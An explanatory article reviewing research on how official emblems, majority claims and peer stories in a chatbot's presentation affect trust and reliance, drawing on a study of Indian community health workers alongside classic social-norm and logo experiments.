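# How Official Emblems, Directive Wording and Peer Stories Affect Trust in AI Chatbots

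## Framing, trust and reliance

A framing cue is a feature of a chatbot's presentation, such as its name, picture, wording or stated source, that changes who seems to be speaking without changing the advice. Anyone who releases a chatbot to the public has to choose some of these features, since omitting a picture or using a flat tone is also a choice about presentation. Researchers in psychology, communication and human-computer interaction study whether such choices affect how much people trust a chatbot and how readily they act on its advice, including advice that is wrong.

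*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) compares four versions of a chatbot's answers among ASHAs, who are community health workers in India. In one example, the chatbot answers that a baby in India should receive BCG, a vaccine against tuberculosis, at birth, or within the first year if the baby missed that dose. The neutral version gives the schedule without citing anyone, and the chatbot is called Info-Bot and pictured as a plain robot. Another version begins with "84% ASHAs in your block" and shows a group of health workers. In the peer version, a named colleague, Radhika, passes on the schedule. The official version opens with "As per Health Department guidelines" and uses the department's emblem as the chatbot's picture.

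India has over a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), according to *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026). They track the health of mothers and children, distribute contraceptives and medicines, help women give birth in a health facility and counsel families. Most are women with a high-school education who come from the communities they serve, and they often wait a long time for expert advice. "In your block" refers to nearby colleagues, since a block is an administrative division of a district. The chatbot's answer is rarely about the ASHA herself, so if she accepts a wrong schedule, the mistake affects a family that never saw the chatbot or its emblem.

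The four versions give the same schedule, but their wording differs slightly. The official one uses the word "must" and adds that a baby who missed the dose should have it as soon as possible. The 84% figure and the remark about Radhika are also factual claims in themselves. A true report that most trained workers follow a schedule is some evidence that the schedule is correct, so it is reasonable for a health worker to give it weight. But anyone can attach the same words to a wrong schedule just as easily.

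### Who sets the cue

The deployer, the organisation that puts the chatbot before users, usually chooses its name, look and tone. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, suggest that people should think of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose aims the deployer sets. They add that those aims rarely match users' well-being, but their essay reports no measurements and doesn't establish this. A health department that wants babies vaccinated, for example, shares that aim with most parents. Their observation about control does apply to every deployer, since someone other than the user decides whether she sees Radhika or an emblem.

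The large language models behind most current chatbots compose each answer afresh, so they may also add cues such as "most parents" or "official guidance recommends" that nobody at the deployer wrote. A deployer that chooses a neutral tone therefore can't guarantee it in every reply. Partly because of this variation, Wadhwa and colleagues used fixed mock-ups instead of a live chatbot. A live model might have answered the same question differently each time, leaving participants to compare different answers instead of different framings.

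Impostors can copy a health department's emblem and name onto an account in a messaging app. Their legal and moral position is quite different from the department's, but a user sees the same emblem in both cases, so she can't use it to tell them apart.

### Why the apparent source matters

A name and a picture can affect how people treat software. One long-standing explanation is that people respond to computers socially. Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues developed this idea in the early 1990s under the name Computers Are Social Actors. In a seminar talk of the same name, Nass (1992) reported that even people who knew computers well judged them by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is more valid than praise of oneself.

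The best-known experiment in this line, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People generally give a kinder assessment of a teacher when the teacher asks for it than when a stranger does. Nass and colleagues had students take a tutoring session and a test on a computer, which then displayed praise of its own teaching. Some students rated the computer on that same machine and others on an identical machine in another room. The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, although the computer had no face or voice and its text never used the word "I". The researchers suggested that the brain evolved to react automatically to social signals, whatever produces them, because only living creatures behaved socially for most of human history.

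That result did not replicate when Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants. The original had twenty, ten in each group. The average was 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new to them. She also allows that participants today may assume that all computers share their data, and so may have been polite on both machines. A third possibility is that the small original sample exaggerated the effect. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still apply to chatbots, because they are newer than desktop computers and give richer social signals. This is reasonable, but if Heyselaar's interpretation is right, the effect should fade as chatbots become ordinary.

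Better evidence comes from studies that compare software with people directly. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies in which participants dealt with either a person or an artificial agent that performed equally well. Participants behaved less generously towards the agents, felt less moral concern about them, and thought them less competent and less likeable, but trust did not differ significantly. The evidence of no difference was strong for trusting behaviour and ambiguous for ratings of trust, which varied widely between studies. It seems that people can depend on software much as they depend on a person without mistaking it for one. The story about Radhika may therefore still affect an ASHA who knows that no Radhika is typing.

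Social response helps explain why a chatbot can seem like a person, but not why an emblem should make a vaccination date more believable. For that, researchers often turn to *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008), an account of mental shortcuts. The name stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, four features of digital media that give people cues. A cue brings to mind a heuristic, a rule of thumb that the person already holds and uses to judge whether the information is credible. Agency, which concerns who or what appears to be the source, matters most here.

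Sundar describes several heuristics that closely fit the vaccination answers. An official source triggers the authority heuristic, by which people find statements from recognised authorities believable. A report of what many others do triggers the bandwagon heuristic, by which people reason that if others think something is good, they should too. By the machine heuristic, people assume that a machine is objective because it has no ideology. A plain robot picture could well trigger this heuristic, so even the neutral version contains a cue. The effect of an emblem "compared with neutral" is therefore its effect compared with a robot, though the robot is still a sensible baseline.

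In an earlier experiment by Sundar and Nass, the apparent source of online news stories affected how readers judged them. Participants read identical stories, and the researchers told them that news editors, the computer, other users or the participants themselves had selected the stories. Participants liked the stories more and rated their quality higher when they believed other users had chosen them than when they believed the editors or they themselves had. They also rated the stories' quality higher when they believed the computer had chosen them than when they believed editors had.

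People use a heuristic only if they notice the cue when making a judgment, the rule comes to mind easily, and the rule is relevant to the matter at hand. All three conditions are easy to meet in health. People have relied on the rule "experts can be trusted" since childhood, and accuracy is what they care about in a medical answer.

They also have few alternatives. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll which found that 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Many of these users lack the medical knowledge to verify what they read. An ASHA knows more than most patients, but she consults a chatbot on her phone during her working day, and Wadhwa and colleagues argue that ASHAs judge it more readily by who seems to be speaking than by any technical sign of quality.

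Psychologists distinguish this quick, heuristic processing from systematic processing, in which a person examines the content itself. Sundar argues that cues can affect careful readers too, because a heuristic can guide systematic processing as well as lead straight to a snap judgement. An emblem might lead one health worker to accept the BCG schedule at a glance and remind another of her official training, prompting her to compare the two. This is realistic, but it is also a weakness in the model, because the same cue could increase or reduce acceptance of a wrong answer. Sundar also notes that one feature of a medium can convey several cues with opposite effects. The model is useful for naming the processes involved, but only experiments can show which has the stronger effect. Sundar was also writing about young people using the websites of 2008.

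### Trust, reliance and compliance

An emblem might change trust, reliance or compliance, which people conflate in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to depend on the chatbot, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is acting on the chatbot's advice, whatever the person believes about it. Compliance is doing what a message directs, whether or not the person believes it is right. When the message is a chatbot's advice, compliance and reliance overlap almost completely. Compliance is useful as a separate term for instructions, reminders and campaigns, where researchers often record only whether people did as directed.

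*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), separates trust as an attitude from reliance as observable behaviour. People sometimes have to rely on a system that they do not trust much, the review notes, and they may express high trust in a system mainly because it agrees with them. For example, an ASHA might doubt an official-looking answer but follow it because she expects her supervisor to hold her to the guidelines. An observer would count her as relying on the chatbot, though her rating of trust might be low. Her neighbour might trust the answer completely and still not act on it, because the family will not open the door.

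Studies of chatbots have found that how much people trust a chatbot can differ from how much they rely on it. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants made an approve-or-reject decision before and after talking to an AI. The AI's warmth and how far it adapted its replies to the participant's context had no significant effect on reliance, and 38 to 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection in every condition. Trust in the AI's competence did predict reliance, though modestly. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) interviewed students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They thought the experts were more knowledgeable but relied on AI because it was easier to approach. Interviews cannot establish how common this pattern is.

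Lower trust does not necessarily mean better judgement either. Zhou, Tu and colleagues gave 500 participants either a generic disclaimer or one of four fuller explanations of the risks of using chatbots for health information. The fuller explanations lowered trust by about 0.45 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but participants did not become more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The experiment did not measure whether participants accepted right or wrong advice, so it cannot show whether their decisions improved.

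### Measuring whether people follow the right answers

To test whether a cue improves judgement, researchers have to include wrong answers deliberately and see how people respond. Wadhwa and colleagues did this and defined four measures. In the formulas, Pr(follow | correct) is the probability that a person follows an answer, given that it is correct.

- Overall trust = Pr(follow | all answers)
- Appropriate trust = Pr(follow | correct)
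- Overreliance = Pr(follow | incorrect)
- Calibrated trust = Pr(follow | correct) − Pr(follow | incorrect)

Despite their names, all four measures count decisions rather than feelings. Participants answered yes or no to whether they would follow the advice, so these are measures of stated reliance, in the terms used above. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate trust" differently, to mean a match between what a person thinks a system can do and what it can do.

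Overall trust is the least informative of the four measures because it depends on how many wrong answers the researcher included. If a is the share of answers that are correct, overall trust equals a × appropriate trust + (1 − a) × overreliance. People who behave the same way will therefore score differently on tests with different shares of correct answers. Calibrated trust does not depend on this share. It ranges from −100 to +100 percentage points and is zero for anyone who follows right and wrong answers at the same rate, including people who follow every answer or none.

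*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that people should avoid both following bad advice and rejecting good advice. Many experiments do not measure whether people do both. Raees and Papangelis describe two common measures, the share of decisions that agree with the AI and the share that change after people see its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was correct.

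A score for calibrated trust mixes prior knowledge with the effect of the cue unless researchers also record each person's own answer before any advice. An ASHA who already knows the BCG schedule will accept the right answer and reject the wrong one whoever appears to be speaking, so her calibrated trust will be high even though the chatbot contributed nothing. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed dealt with this by using measures that depend on that first answer. The researchers could then count how often people who started out wrong moved to correct advice, and how often people who started out right held on against wrong advice. Without a first answer, a comparison between framings can still be fair if researchers assign people to framings at random, since prior knowledge should then be about equal across the groups.

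In an invented example, users of chatbot A follow 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Users of chatbot B follow 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Calibrated trust, the difference between the two rates, is 10 points for A and 60 for B. By this measure, B appears to be clearly the better design.

If each chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right, users of A follow 810 right answers and 80 wrong ones, while users of B follow 720 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Users of A therefore follow 90 more right answers and 60 more wrong ones. If a person gains g by following a right answer instead of ignoring it, and loses c by following a wrong one, A does better overall when 90g is greater than 60c, or c is less than 1.5g. So A is more useful than B, despite its far worse calibration, if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right answer does good.

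The threshold moves a long way with accuracy. The table keeps the same habits of following and changes only the number of right answers.

| Right answers in 1,000 | Extra right answers followed with A | Extra wrong answers followed with A | A does better if c is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 300 | 0.17 × g |
| 900 | 90 | 60 | 1.5 × g |
| 990 | 99 | 6 | 16.5 × g |

So scores for trust and calibrated trust cannot show which design is better without information about how often the chatbot is right and what is at stake. For questions about clinic opening hours, with a chatbot that is right 99% of the time, A would be the sensible choice. For questions about the warning signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, a single wrong answer that delays a referral could outweigh many small gains, and B would be safer even at high accuracy. The calculation is simplified because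 it treats all right answers as equally valuable and all wrong answers as equally harmful, and assumes that people keep the same habits as the chatbot improves.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two would have decided differently. They compare this with the level that a perfectly rational person with the same information would choose to get the best expected result. People over-rely when they follow the AI more often than the rational person would, so following a wrong answer is not in itself over-reliance. If a chatbot is usually right and the user cannot spot its errors, it may be rational to follow all of its answers, even the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues therefore count two losses separately: the loss from following the AI too often or too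 seldom, and the loss from failing to tell when the AI's recommendation is the better one.

To apply this distinction to the invented example, suppose a third group of users follows every answer. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, they follow 90 more right answers than the users of A and 20 more wrong ones, so they do better than the users of A as long as c is less than 4.5 times g. A beats B only when c is less than 1.5 times g, so whenever A is preferable to B, following every answer is better still. The users of A benefit from the chatbot's accuracy and hardly at all from their own discernment, so they would have little protection if its accuracy fell.

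## Norms about what is approved and what is common

The chatbot version that begins "84% ASHAs in your block" appeals to a descriptive norm, which is a belief about what most others do. The version that cites the Health Department appeals to an injunctive norm, which is a belief about what others, often authorities, approve or expect.

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, argue that these beliefs motivate people differently. A descriptive norm gives a person evidence that an action is probably sensible, since everyone does it, and copying others saves her the trouble of working out what to do. An injunctive norm gives her a reason to expect approval or punishment. The two usually agree, because people mostly do what they approve of, but they can conflict, as when most drivers break a speed limit that most also think others should keep.

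Wadhwa and colleagues wrote a conflict of this kind into their test materials. A mother wants to give birth in a health facility, her family resists, and the correct answer is that the ASHA should keep counselling the family. In the wrong answer for the majority version, 81% of ASHAs in the block accept the family's decision and stop counselling. If that figure were true, the ASHA could not do both what most of her colleagues do and what her training requires.

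An official guideline, however, is more than an injunctive norm. An ASHA may follow it because she expects to answer to her supervisor, or because she thinks the department's doctors know best. In the second case, she treats the guideline as evidence, as she would a descriptive norm. If an official framing changes her decision, the change alone does not show which of these reasons was responsible.

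### Littering and the focus of attention

By 1990 psychologists disagreed about whether social norms explained much behaviour. Cialdini and his co-authors proposed that a norm guides behaviour mainly when something draws a person's attention to it. They called this the focus theory of normative conduct and tested it in five field experiments on littering, which many people do even though most disapprove of it.

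In the first experiment, 139 people returned to their cars in a hospital garage that the researchers had either cleaned or covered with litter. Each driver found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, and there was no bin. On the way to the car, some drivers saw a member of the research team drop a handbill on the floor, while others saw a team member walk past without dropping one.

| Share of drivers who littered | Clean garage | Littered garage |
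|---|---|---|
| Team member walked past | 14% | 32% |
| Team member dropped a handbill | 6% | 54% |

Littering fell in the clean garage when drivers saw the team member drop a handbill, although simple imitation would have raised it in both garages. According to focus theory, the falling handbill drew drivers' attention to the floor, where they could see whether most people littered.

The fall from 14% to 6% could have been due to chance, so the researchers tested for it again with 484 residents of a student dormitory, who found fliers in their mailboxes. In a clean lobby, 10.7% of them littered. When the lobby contained a single hollowed-out piece of watermelon rind, only 3.6% did, a statistically significant drop. When it was full of litter, 26.7% did.

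The researchers got the idea for testing an injunctive norm by accident. On a windy day, litter in the garage blew into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it, and almost nobody littered. They then repeated the garage experiment with 127 people, alternating every two hours between swept piles and scattered litter. When the team member dropped a handbill, 45% of people littered among scattered litter and 18% among swept piles. When the team member only walked past, the figures were 33% and 29%. The piles were a sign that someone disapproved of littering, but they made little difference unless the dropped handbill drew attention to them.

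In the last experiment, 259 library visitors found handbills on their cars. When the handbill asked people not to litter, 10% dropped it. The rate rose to 15% when the message was about recycling, 18% for turning off lights, 22% for voting and 25% for visiting an art museum. Messages further from the norm against littering reminded people of that norm less.

The researchers could not measure attention in any of these settings. They also acknowledged that a lone piece of litter might remind people that others disapprove of littering, in which case the dormitory result would not be about descriptive norms. Later work supports the general theory better than it supports the finding about a single piece of litter. In another article titled *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000) reported three more experiments with 552 adults, who followed the norm against littering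 only when their attention was on it. But FORRT's *Social Norms*, an overview from a network that promotes reproducible research, describes a 2021 replication in which even one piece of litter could lead people to litter.

### When the common behaviour is the wrong one

Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona used to see a sign warning that people were stealing 14 tons of fossilised wood a year. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that such warnings made theft look normal. Over five weekends, with 2,655 visitors, they put one of four signs at the start of three paths and counted how many marked pieces of wood disappeared.

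| Sign | Type of norm | Pieces taken |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | Injunctive | 5 of 300 (1.67%) |
| Please leave the wood | Injunctive | 16 of 300 (5.33%) |
| The vast majority of visitors have left the wood | Descriptive | 15 of 300 (5.00%) |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | Descriptive | 19 of 240 (7.92%) |

The plea not to remove wood led to significantly less theft than the other signs combined, and the sign about past thefts led to significantly more. The study had no path without a sign, so the researchers could not tell whether the sign about past thefts increased stealing or merely failed to prevent it. The counts are also small, and the analysis treated the pieces as independent even though one visitor could take several.

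The experiment still points to a practical problem, which is that a true majority claim can encourage good practice only where most people already follow it. It makes the wrong thing look normal where most people do the wrong thing. Wadhwa and colleagues cite experiments in India and Colombia in which descriptive norms had no effect or did harm because few people had adopted the behaviour.

One alternative is a dynamic norm, a statement that more and more people are doing something. In *Unpacking Dynamic Norms*, Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff pooled studies of such messages about environmental behaviour. Messages that also conveyed approval had a larger effect than those that only described the trend.

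In hotel towel reuse, the common behaviour is also the desired one. *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008) compared signs asking guests to reuse their towels. Of the guests who read a standard appeal to protect the environment, 35.1% reused them, compared with 44.1% of those who read that almost 75% of guests took part. In a second experiment, the claim worked best when it described people who had stayed in the same room. Wadhwa and colleagues changed "many ASHAs" to "ASHAs in your block" after local field staff gave them similar advice.

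When other researchers repeated the towel experiment in German hotels, the majority claim did no better than the environmental appeal. *Using Normative Social Influence to Promote Conservation Among Hotel Guests* reports three experiments in which the majority claim did have an effect, which was larger when the message also conveyed approval. A majority claim can evidently increase towel reuse, but it does not do so reliably.

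### Why low users used more electricity

Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, left messages on the doors of 290 homes in San Marcos, California. Each message gave the household's own daily electricity use, the neighbourhood average and tips for saving energy. For a random half of the homes, the researchers also drew a face on the message, smiling if the household used less than average and frowning if it used more. They then read the meters themselves.

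| Household | Message | Before (kWh a day) | After (kWh a day) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and frown | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and smile | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

The campaign was meant to save energy, so the increase among low users who saw only the average was a backfire. Schultz and colleagues explain that people treat an average as a standard and measure their distance from it in both directions. A household that uses 10 units a day and reads that its neighbours use 15 starts to see its low use as a departure from what is normal, or as a sacrifice that nobody else is making, so it relaxes and drifts towards the average. The smile adds an injunctive norm. The household now knows that others approve of its unusually low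 use, which gives it a reason to stay where it is.

Among homes that saw only the average, the increase in use by low users almost cancelled the savings by high users. The 64 high users together saved about 78 kWh a day and the 79 low users together added about 70, for a net saving of roughly 0.05 kWh per home. Homes that also received a face saved an average of about 0.6 kWh a day. A campaign that reaches everyone can therefore change many people's behaviour and still have an average effect close to zero.

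A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is regression to the mean. The researchers sorted homes by a single baseline reading, and a family that was away for some of that time would look like a low user and then return to its usual consumption with or without a message. Schultz and colleagues could not measure this effect because every group received a message. *The power of regression to the mean* (2015) reports two follow-up studies of students' consumption of fruit and of unhealthy snacks, which included groups that received no message. The norm messages had no effect compared with no message in either study.

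Chance decided which low users received a smile, so regression to the mean cannot explain a difference between those who did and those who did not. But the difference is uncertain. Homes without a smile increased their use by 0.65 kWh more than homes with one, and the published test statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45, so chance could easily have produced a gap of that size. At the final reading, three weeks after the second message, the gap was 0.88 kWh with a standard error of about 0.43, which is close to the usual threshold for significance. The backfire is plausible, and focus theory predicts it, but this experiment does not firmly establish it.

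The evidence that comparisons with neighbours can save energy is much stronger. The company Opower built on the 2007 study by sending households regular reports that compared their energy use with that of similar homes and marked low use with approval. In a retrospective article, Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2018) report average savings of 2 to 5% across more than 100 deployments, measured against randomly chosen homes that received no reports. When reports stopped in one large trial, about half of the effect remained. The reports combined personal feedback with both kinds of norm, so the savings can't be attributed to any one of the three.

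Politically conservative households that used more than the norm and showed no other sign of environmental commitment instead increased their consumption after receiving the reports. Schultz and colleagues suggest that these households saw conservation as the norm of a group they wanted to keep their distance from. How well a majority claim works depends on whether the reader wants to belong to the majority.

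### The 89 trials of health messages

Medical advice differs from energy use and towels. Wadhwa and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 89 randomised trials as evidence that norm messages have largely null average effects on health behaviour. That meta-analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025), pooled results from 85,759 participants in trials on behaviour such as diet, screening, vaccination and doctors' prescribing. The messages came by letter, text message, poster, screen or voice.

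Before any correction, the average effect was 0.14 of a standard deviation, which means an average person who received a norm message would do better than about 56% of the people who did not (50% would mean no effect). But suspiciously many small trials had positive results, as one would expect if researchers tend not to publish their failures. After the team corrected for this, the estimate fell to 0.01, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.09.

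The corrected estimate may not be final, because it relies on a statistical model of which results go unpublished. Trials with a low risk of bias had a somewhat larger uncorrected effect, 0.19, when a smaller one would be expected if poor methods had produced the whole result. Results also varied widely between trials. Still, anyone adding "most people do this" to a health message should expect little effect on average.

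The analysis covers descriptive norms much better than injunctive ones, with 79 trials of descriptive messages, four of injunctive messages and six of both. It also excluded developing countries, so it has no trials with workers like the ASHAs. Tang, Rhodes and colleagues (2021), in *How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours*, reviewed 106 trials with health workers and found a very small average effect, somewhat below 0.1. Messages from a credible source had a larger effect, 0.30, though clinicians may treat an expert's endorsement as evidence rather than as a norm.

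Null results also occur outside health. In a trial with 4,298 university students, Silva and John (2017, *Social norms don't always work*) found that a norm message did not make late payers more likely to pay their tuition fees.

One reason for the weak results may be that the messages told people what they already believed. If people already think that most others attend screening, telling them so cannot change their belief. Only ten of the 89 trials asked participants beforehand what they thought was normal. In the University of Innsbruck's *Health Campaigns*, Sarah Flecke, who co-wrote the analysis, says that people may know what is healthy but have other reasons for not doing it. She advises policymakers to be cautious about norm messages, but does not conclude that they never work.

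### Whether a chatbot makes norms more persuasive

Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that broadcast messages fail because they lack personal contact. A chatbot has a name and a picture and replies to the user's own question, so a claim about her peers might feel like something a person told her directly.

If this is right, norm messages should work better the more personal they are. The 89 trials offer little support for this. After correction, no way of delivering the message did better than the rest, and the 27 trials that compared people's own behaviour with that of others did no better than trials of general claims. But the trials hardly tested human contact, since only two results came from spoken messages alone. One was an effect of 0.14 on diet among 540 people, and the other was −0.02 on sunscreen use in a comparison of 22 people with 8.

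A direct test would need four groups that receive the same advice, either from a chatbot or by text message, and either with or without a majority claim. Personal contact would explain the earlier failures only if adding the claim increased persuasion more in the chatbot than in the text message. If the chatbot persuaded people equally well with and without the claim, the norm would have no effect there. Wadhwa and colleagues' experiment, which includes the 84% version, can't test this explanation because it showed ASHAs static pictures of a single question and answer and had no broadcast version for comparison.

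A chatbot differs from a broadcast in another way that may matter more. A campaign to eat more vegetables reaches people who already know that vegetables are good for them, often while they are thinking about something else. An ASHA who asks a chatbot about the BCG vaccine doesn't know the answer or is unsure of it, and she is thinking about the question. A figure about her colleagues gives her evidence about what is true, whereas the campaign mostly tries to motivate people to act on what they know. So even if norm messages had failed completely in the 89 trials, "84% ASHAs" might still make a vaccination date more believable.

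Some evidence on chatbots' claims about what most people do comes from online shopping. In *Testing Nudging Strategies within Conversational Agents*, Rüger, Janssen and colleagues recruited 110 students in June 2025 and asked them to imagine buying a €59.99 hoodie. Each student saw one of two screenshots of a chatbot handling the checkout. 47 students saw that the chatbot had already selected a more sustainable form of shipping, while the other 63 read that 76% of other customers had chosen it. Students then rated, on six-point scales, how likely they were to choose standard shipping instead and how much they felt the chatbot had guided their decision.

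The majority claim seemed to work better. Students who saw it rated their likelihood of choosing standard shipping at 3.66 on average, compared with 4.48 for those who saw the preselected option. They also felt more guided (3.89 versus 3.06). Rüger and colleagues call this rating "perceived manipulation", although a person can feel guided by a helpful shop assistant without feeling manipulated.

The experiment made it hard for the preselected option to have an effect. Such defaults work largely because people leave them unchanged, and the students could not do that because they had to rate their likely choice on a scale. The experiment also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the majority claim may have increased sustainable choices, or the preselected option may have put some students off.

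Rüger and colleagues also tested whether feeling guided could account for the difference in shipping choices. In their model, the majority claim raised the feeling of being guided by 0.83 points, and each additional point was associated with a 0.233-point lower likelihood of choosing standard shipping. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about −0.19, roughly a quarter of the total difference of 0.82. The remaining direct effect, −0.62, just missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

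The researchers conclude that the claim worked partly through perceived manipulation, but the data would look much the same if the influence ran the other way. Students answered both questions after seeing the screenshot, so a student who had decided to follow the 76% could reasonably report that the chatbot had guided her. Either way, students who felt more guided were more willing to go along, and the group showed no sign of reactance, the pushback psychologists often expect when people notice pressure. However, German students tend to hold strong environmental views and may not have minded pressure towards a choice they already favoured.

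## Official emblems and trust in the institution behind them

An institutional emblem is a logo, seal or name that links a chatbot to an organisation such as a ministry, health service or university. The Health Department's emblem on the ASHAs' chatbot could mean that the department built the chatbot, recommends it, has tested it, or will take responsibility for its mistakes. Each would give an ASHA a different reason to trust an answer, but she can't tell from the emblem which are true.

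### What an emblem can mean

GOV.UK Chat is the British government's chatbot for questions about topics such as tax, benefits and visas. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built the software that finds relevant government pages and checks the answers. The language model that writes the answers comes from Anthropic, an American AI company, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record of how the tool works. An earlier version used a model from OpenAI. Both versions had the same name, so users could learn from it who had assembled the product but not which company's model wrote the answers.

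An organisation can also endorse a chatbot that it did not help build. For *Usability and Credibility of a COVID-19 Vaccine Chatbot*, Weeks, Sangha and colleagues (2023) interviewed people about Vira, which Johns Hopkins University and IBM built to answer questions about COVID-19 vaccines. One health worker said that once her health department approved Vira, she would use it whenever she didn't know an answer or wanted to double-check her own work. The department's approval would suggest that someone with expertise had looked at Vira's answers, although it would not improve them.

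Certification is a stronger claim than endorsement because it means an outside body has tested the product against a stated standard. But the test may not cover what the user cares about. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test how well GOV.UK Chat resists jailbreaking (attempts to trick a chatbot into giving harmful or inappropriate answers). A seal for passing that test would be no evidence that an answer about childcare was right. AI products also change quickly, so a certificate for the version of GOV.UK Chat that ran on OpenAI's model would be little evidence about the version that runs on Anthropic's.

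An emblem may also lead users to think that the organisation will take responsibility for errors. According to the public record, GOV.UK Chat has a senior official as its named owner, but the tool does not replace official advice and users should check each answer against the linked pages. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), which announced the launch, states that the chatbot "does not attempt to provide advice". Yet trial participants said that its answers helped them decide what to do next. Someone who acts on a wrong answer about tax may assume that the government stands behind it, even though the government has asked her to check it.

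An emblem can also be false in all these senses, as when an impostor copies it, often illegally, to exploit the trust that the real institution earned.

### How trust transfers

Trust transfer occurs when trust in a known institution carries over to an unfamiliar product linked with it. In *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, Recchia, Moser and Freeman (2024) theorise that people should trust the unfamiliar party more if it seems to work closely with the institution and if the two seem similar. A logo visibly links the two, so it should strengthen both impressions. On this account, an NHS logo should increase trust in a cancer tool more than in a tax calculator.

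Some kinds of trust in an institution may carry over to a chatbot bearing its emblem better than others. People can judge an organisation's ability, its benevolence (whether it means well by them) and its integrity separately. A patient might think a drug company is very capable without believing that it puts her interests first. Its logo could then make a chatbot's survival estimate seem more expert but no more honest.

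Much of the research on certification seals concerns websites. In one study that Recchia and colleagues review, people thought better of these logos if they recognised them and approved of outside certification, which in turn raised their trust. Later studies found that only some logos increased trust, but that a brief look could be enough and even unfamiliar logos could have surprisingly strong effects. A logo may only need to seem familiar. If that were also true of chatbots, an invented seal could work about as well as a real one, and honest deployers would gain little from certification. But chatbot users have more to go on than visitors to a shop's website, since they can see how well the chatbot answers questions they already understand.

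Some users explain their trust in a chatbot by naming the institution behind it. Nearly all of the 11 people whom Weeks and colleagues interviewed said the chatbot Vira was trustworthy because it came from Johns Hopkins and not from the government or a drug company. Half of them thought the university had missed an opportunity by putting its logo at the foot of the page. One health worker did not trust Vira because she didn't know who was sponsoring it or where her information would go. Other design features weakened the effect of the university's name, including Vira's smiling cartoon mascot, which half of the young interviewees found too childish.

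These interviewees were unusually likely to think well of Johns Hopkins. Weeks and colleagues recruited participants through advertisements carrying the university's branding and excluded anyone certain to refuse a vaccine. All 11 interviewees had been vaccinated, as had 55 of the 58 questionnaire respondents. Interviewees also may not have given their real reasons, since someone who liked Vira's answers might mention Johns Hopkins because it is a respectable reason.

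A stricter test is possible, because trust transfer predicts that an emblem will matter most to people who trust the institution. It should do little for people who don't, and may put them off. A simple model of this is:

trust in the chatbot = a + b × emblem + c × institutional trust + d × (emblem × institutional trust)

Here emblem is 1 if the emblem is present and 0 if it is absent, and institutional trust is a person's trust in the institution minus the average. The emblem's effect on the rating is b for a person with average trust. Without an emblem, the rating changes by c for each additional point of institutional trust. The emblem's effect changes by d for each additional point of trust, and trust transfer requires d to be positive. A large c isn't enough to show transfer, because some people trust most things and would rate both a university and an unbranded chatbot highly.

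### Logos on a cancer prognosis tool

Recchia and colleagues tested logos in an experiment with Predict, an online calculator rather than a chatbot, which estimates how cancer patients are likely to fare under different treatments. The real version for breast cancer carries the logos of the University of Cambridge and the NHS. The researchers adapted it to kidney cancer and asked participants to imagine they had just been diagnosed and had to choose between monitoring the tumour and having part of the kidney removed. Participants made a choice, saw the tool's estimates once, rated how accurate, certain, reliable and trustworthy the tool was, and chose again.

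After a pilot, the team ran one experiment with 1,777 people in the UK and another with 2,068 people from an international sample, for a total of 4,724 participants including the pilot. In the two experiments, the team randomly assigned each participant to see the logo of Cambridge, the NHS or the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, or no logo. The team also randomly varied whether the tool came with no caution, a statement that the true benefits might be higher or lower, or a statement that its estimates were "less well tested" for people like the participant. The estimates were always the same.

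The logos barely affected trust. In the first experiment, they accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in how trustworthy people found the tool. The only reliable difference in trust was between the Cambridge and GlaxoSmithKline logos, and no logo differed reliably from having none. Logos also did not predict whether people changed their choice of treatment. In the international experiment, they again had no consistent effect on trust.

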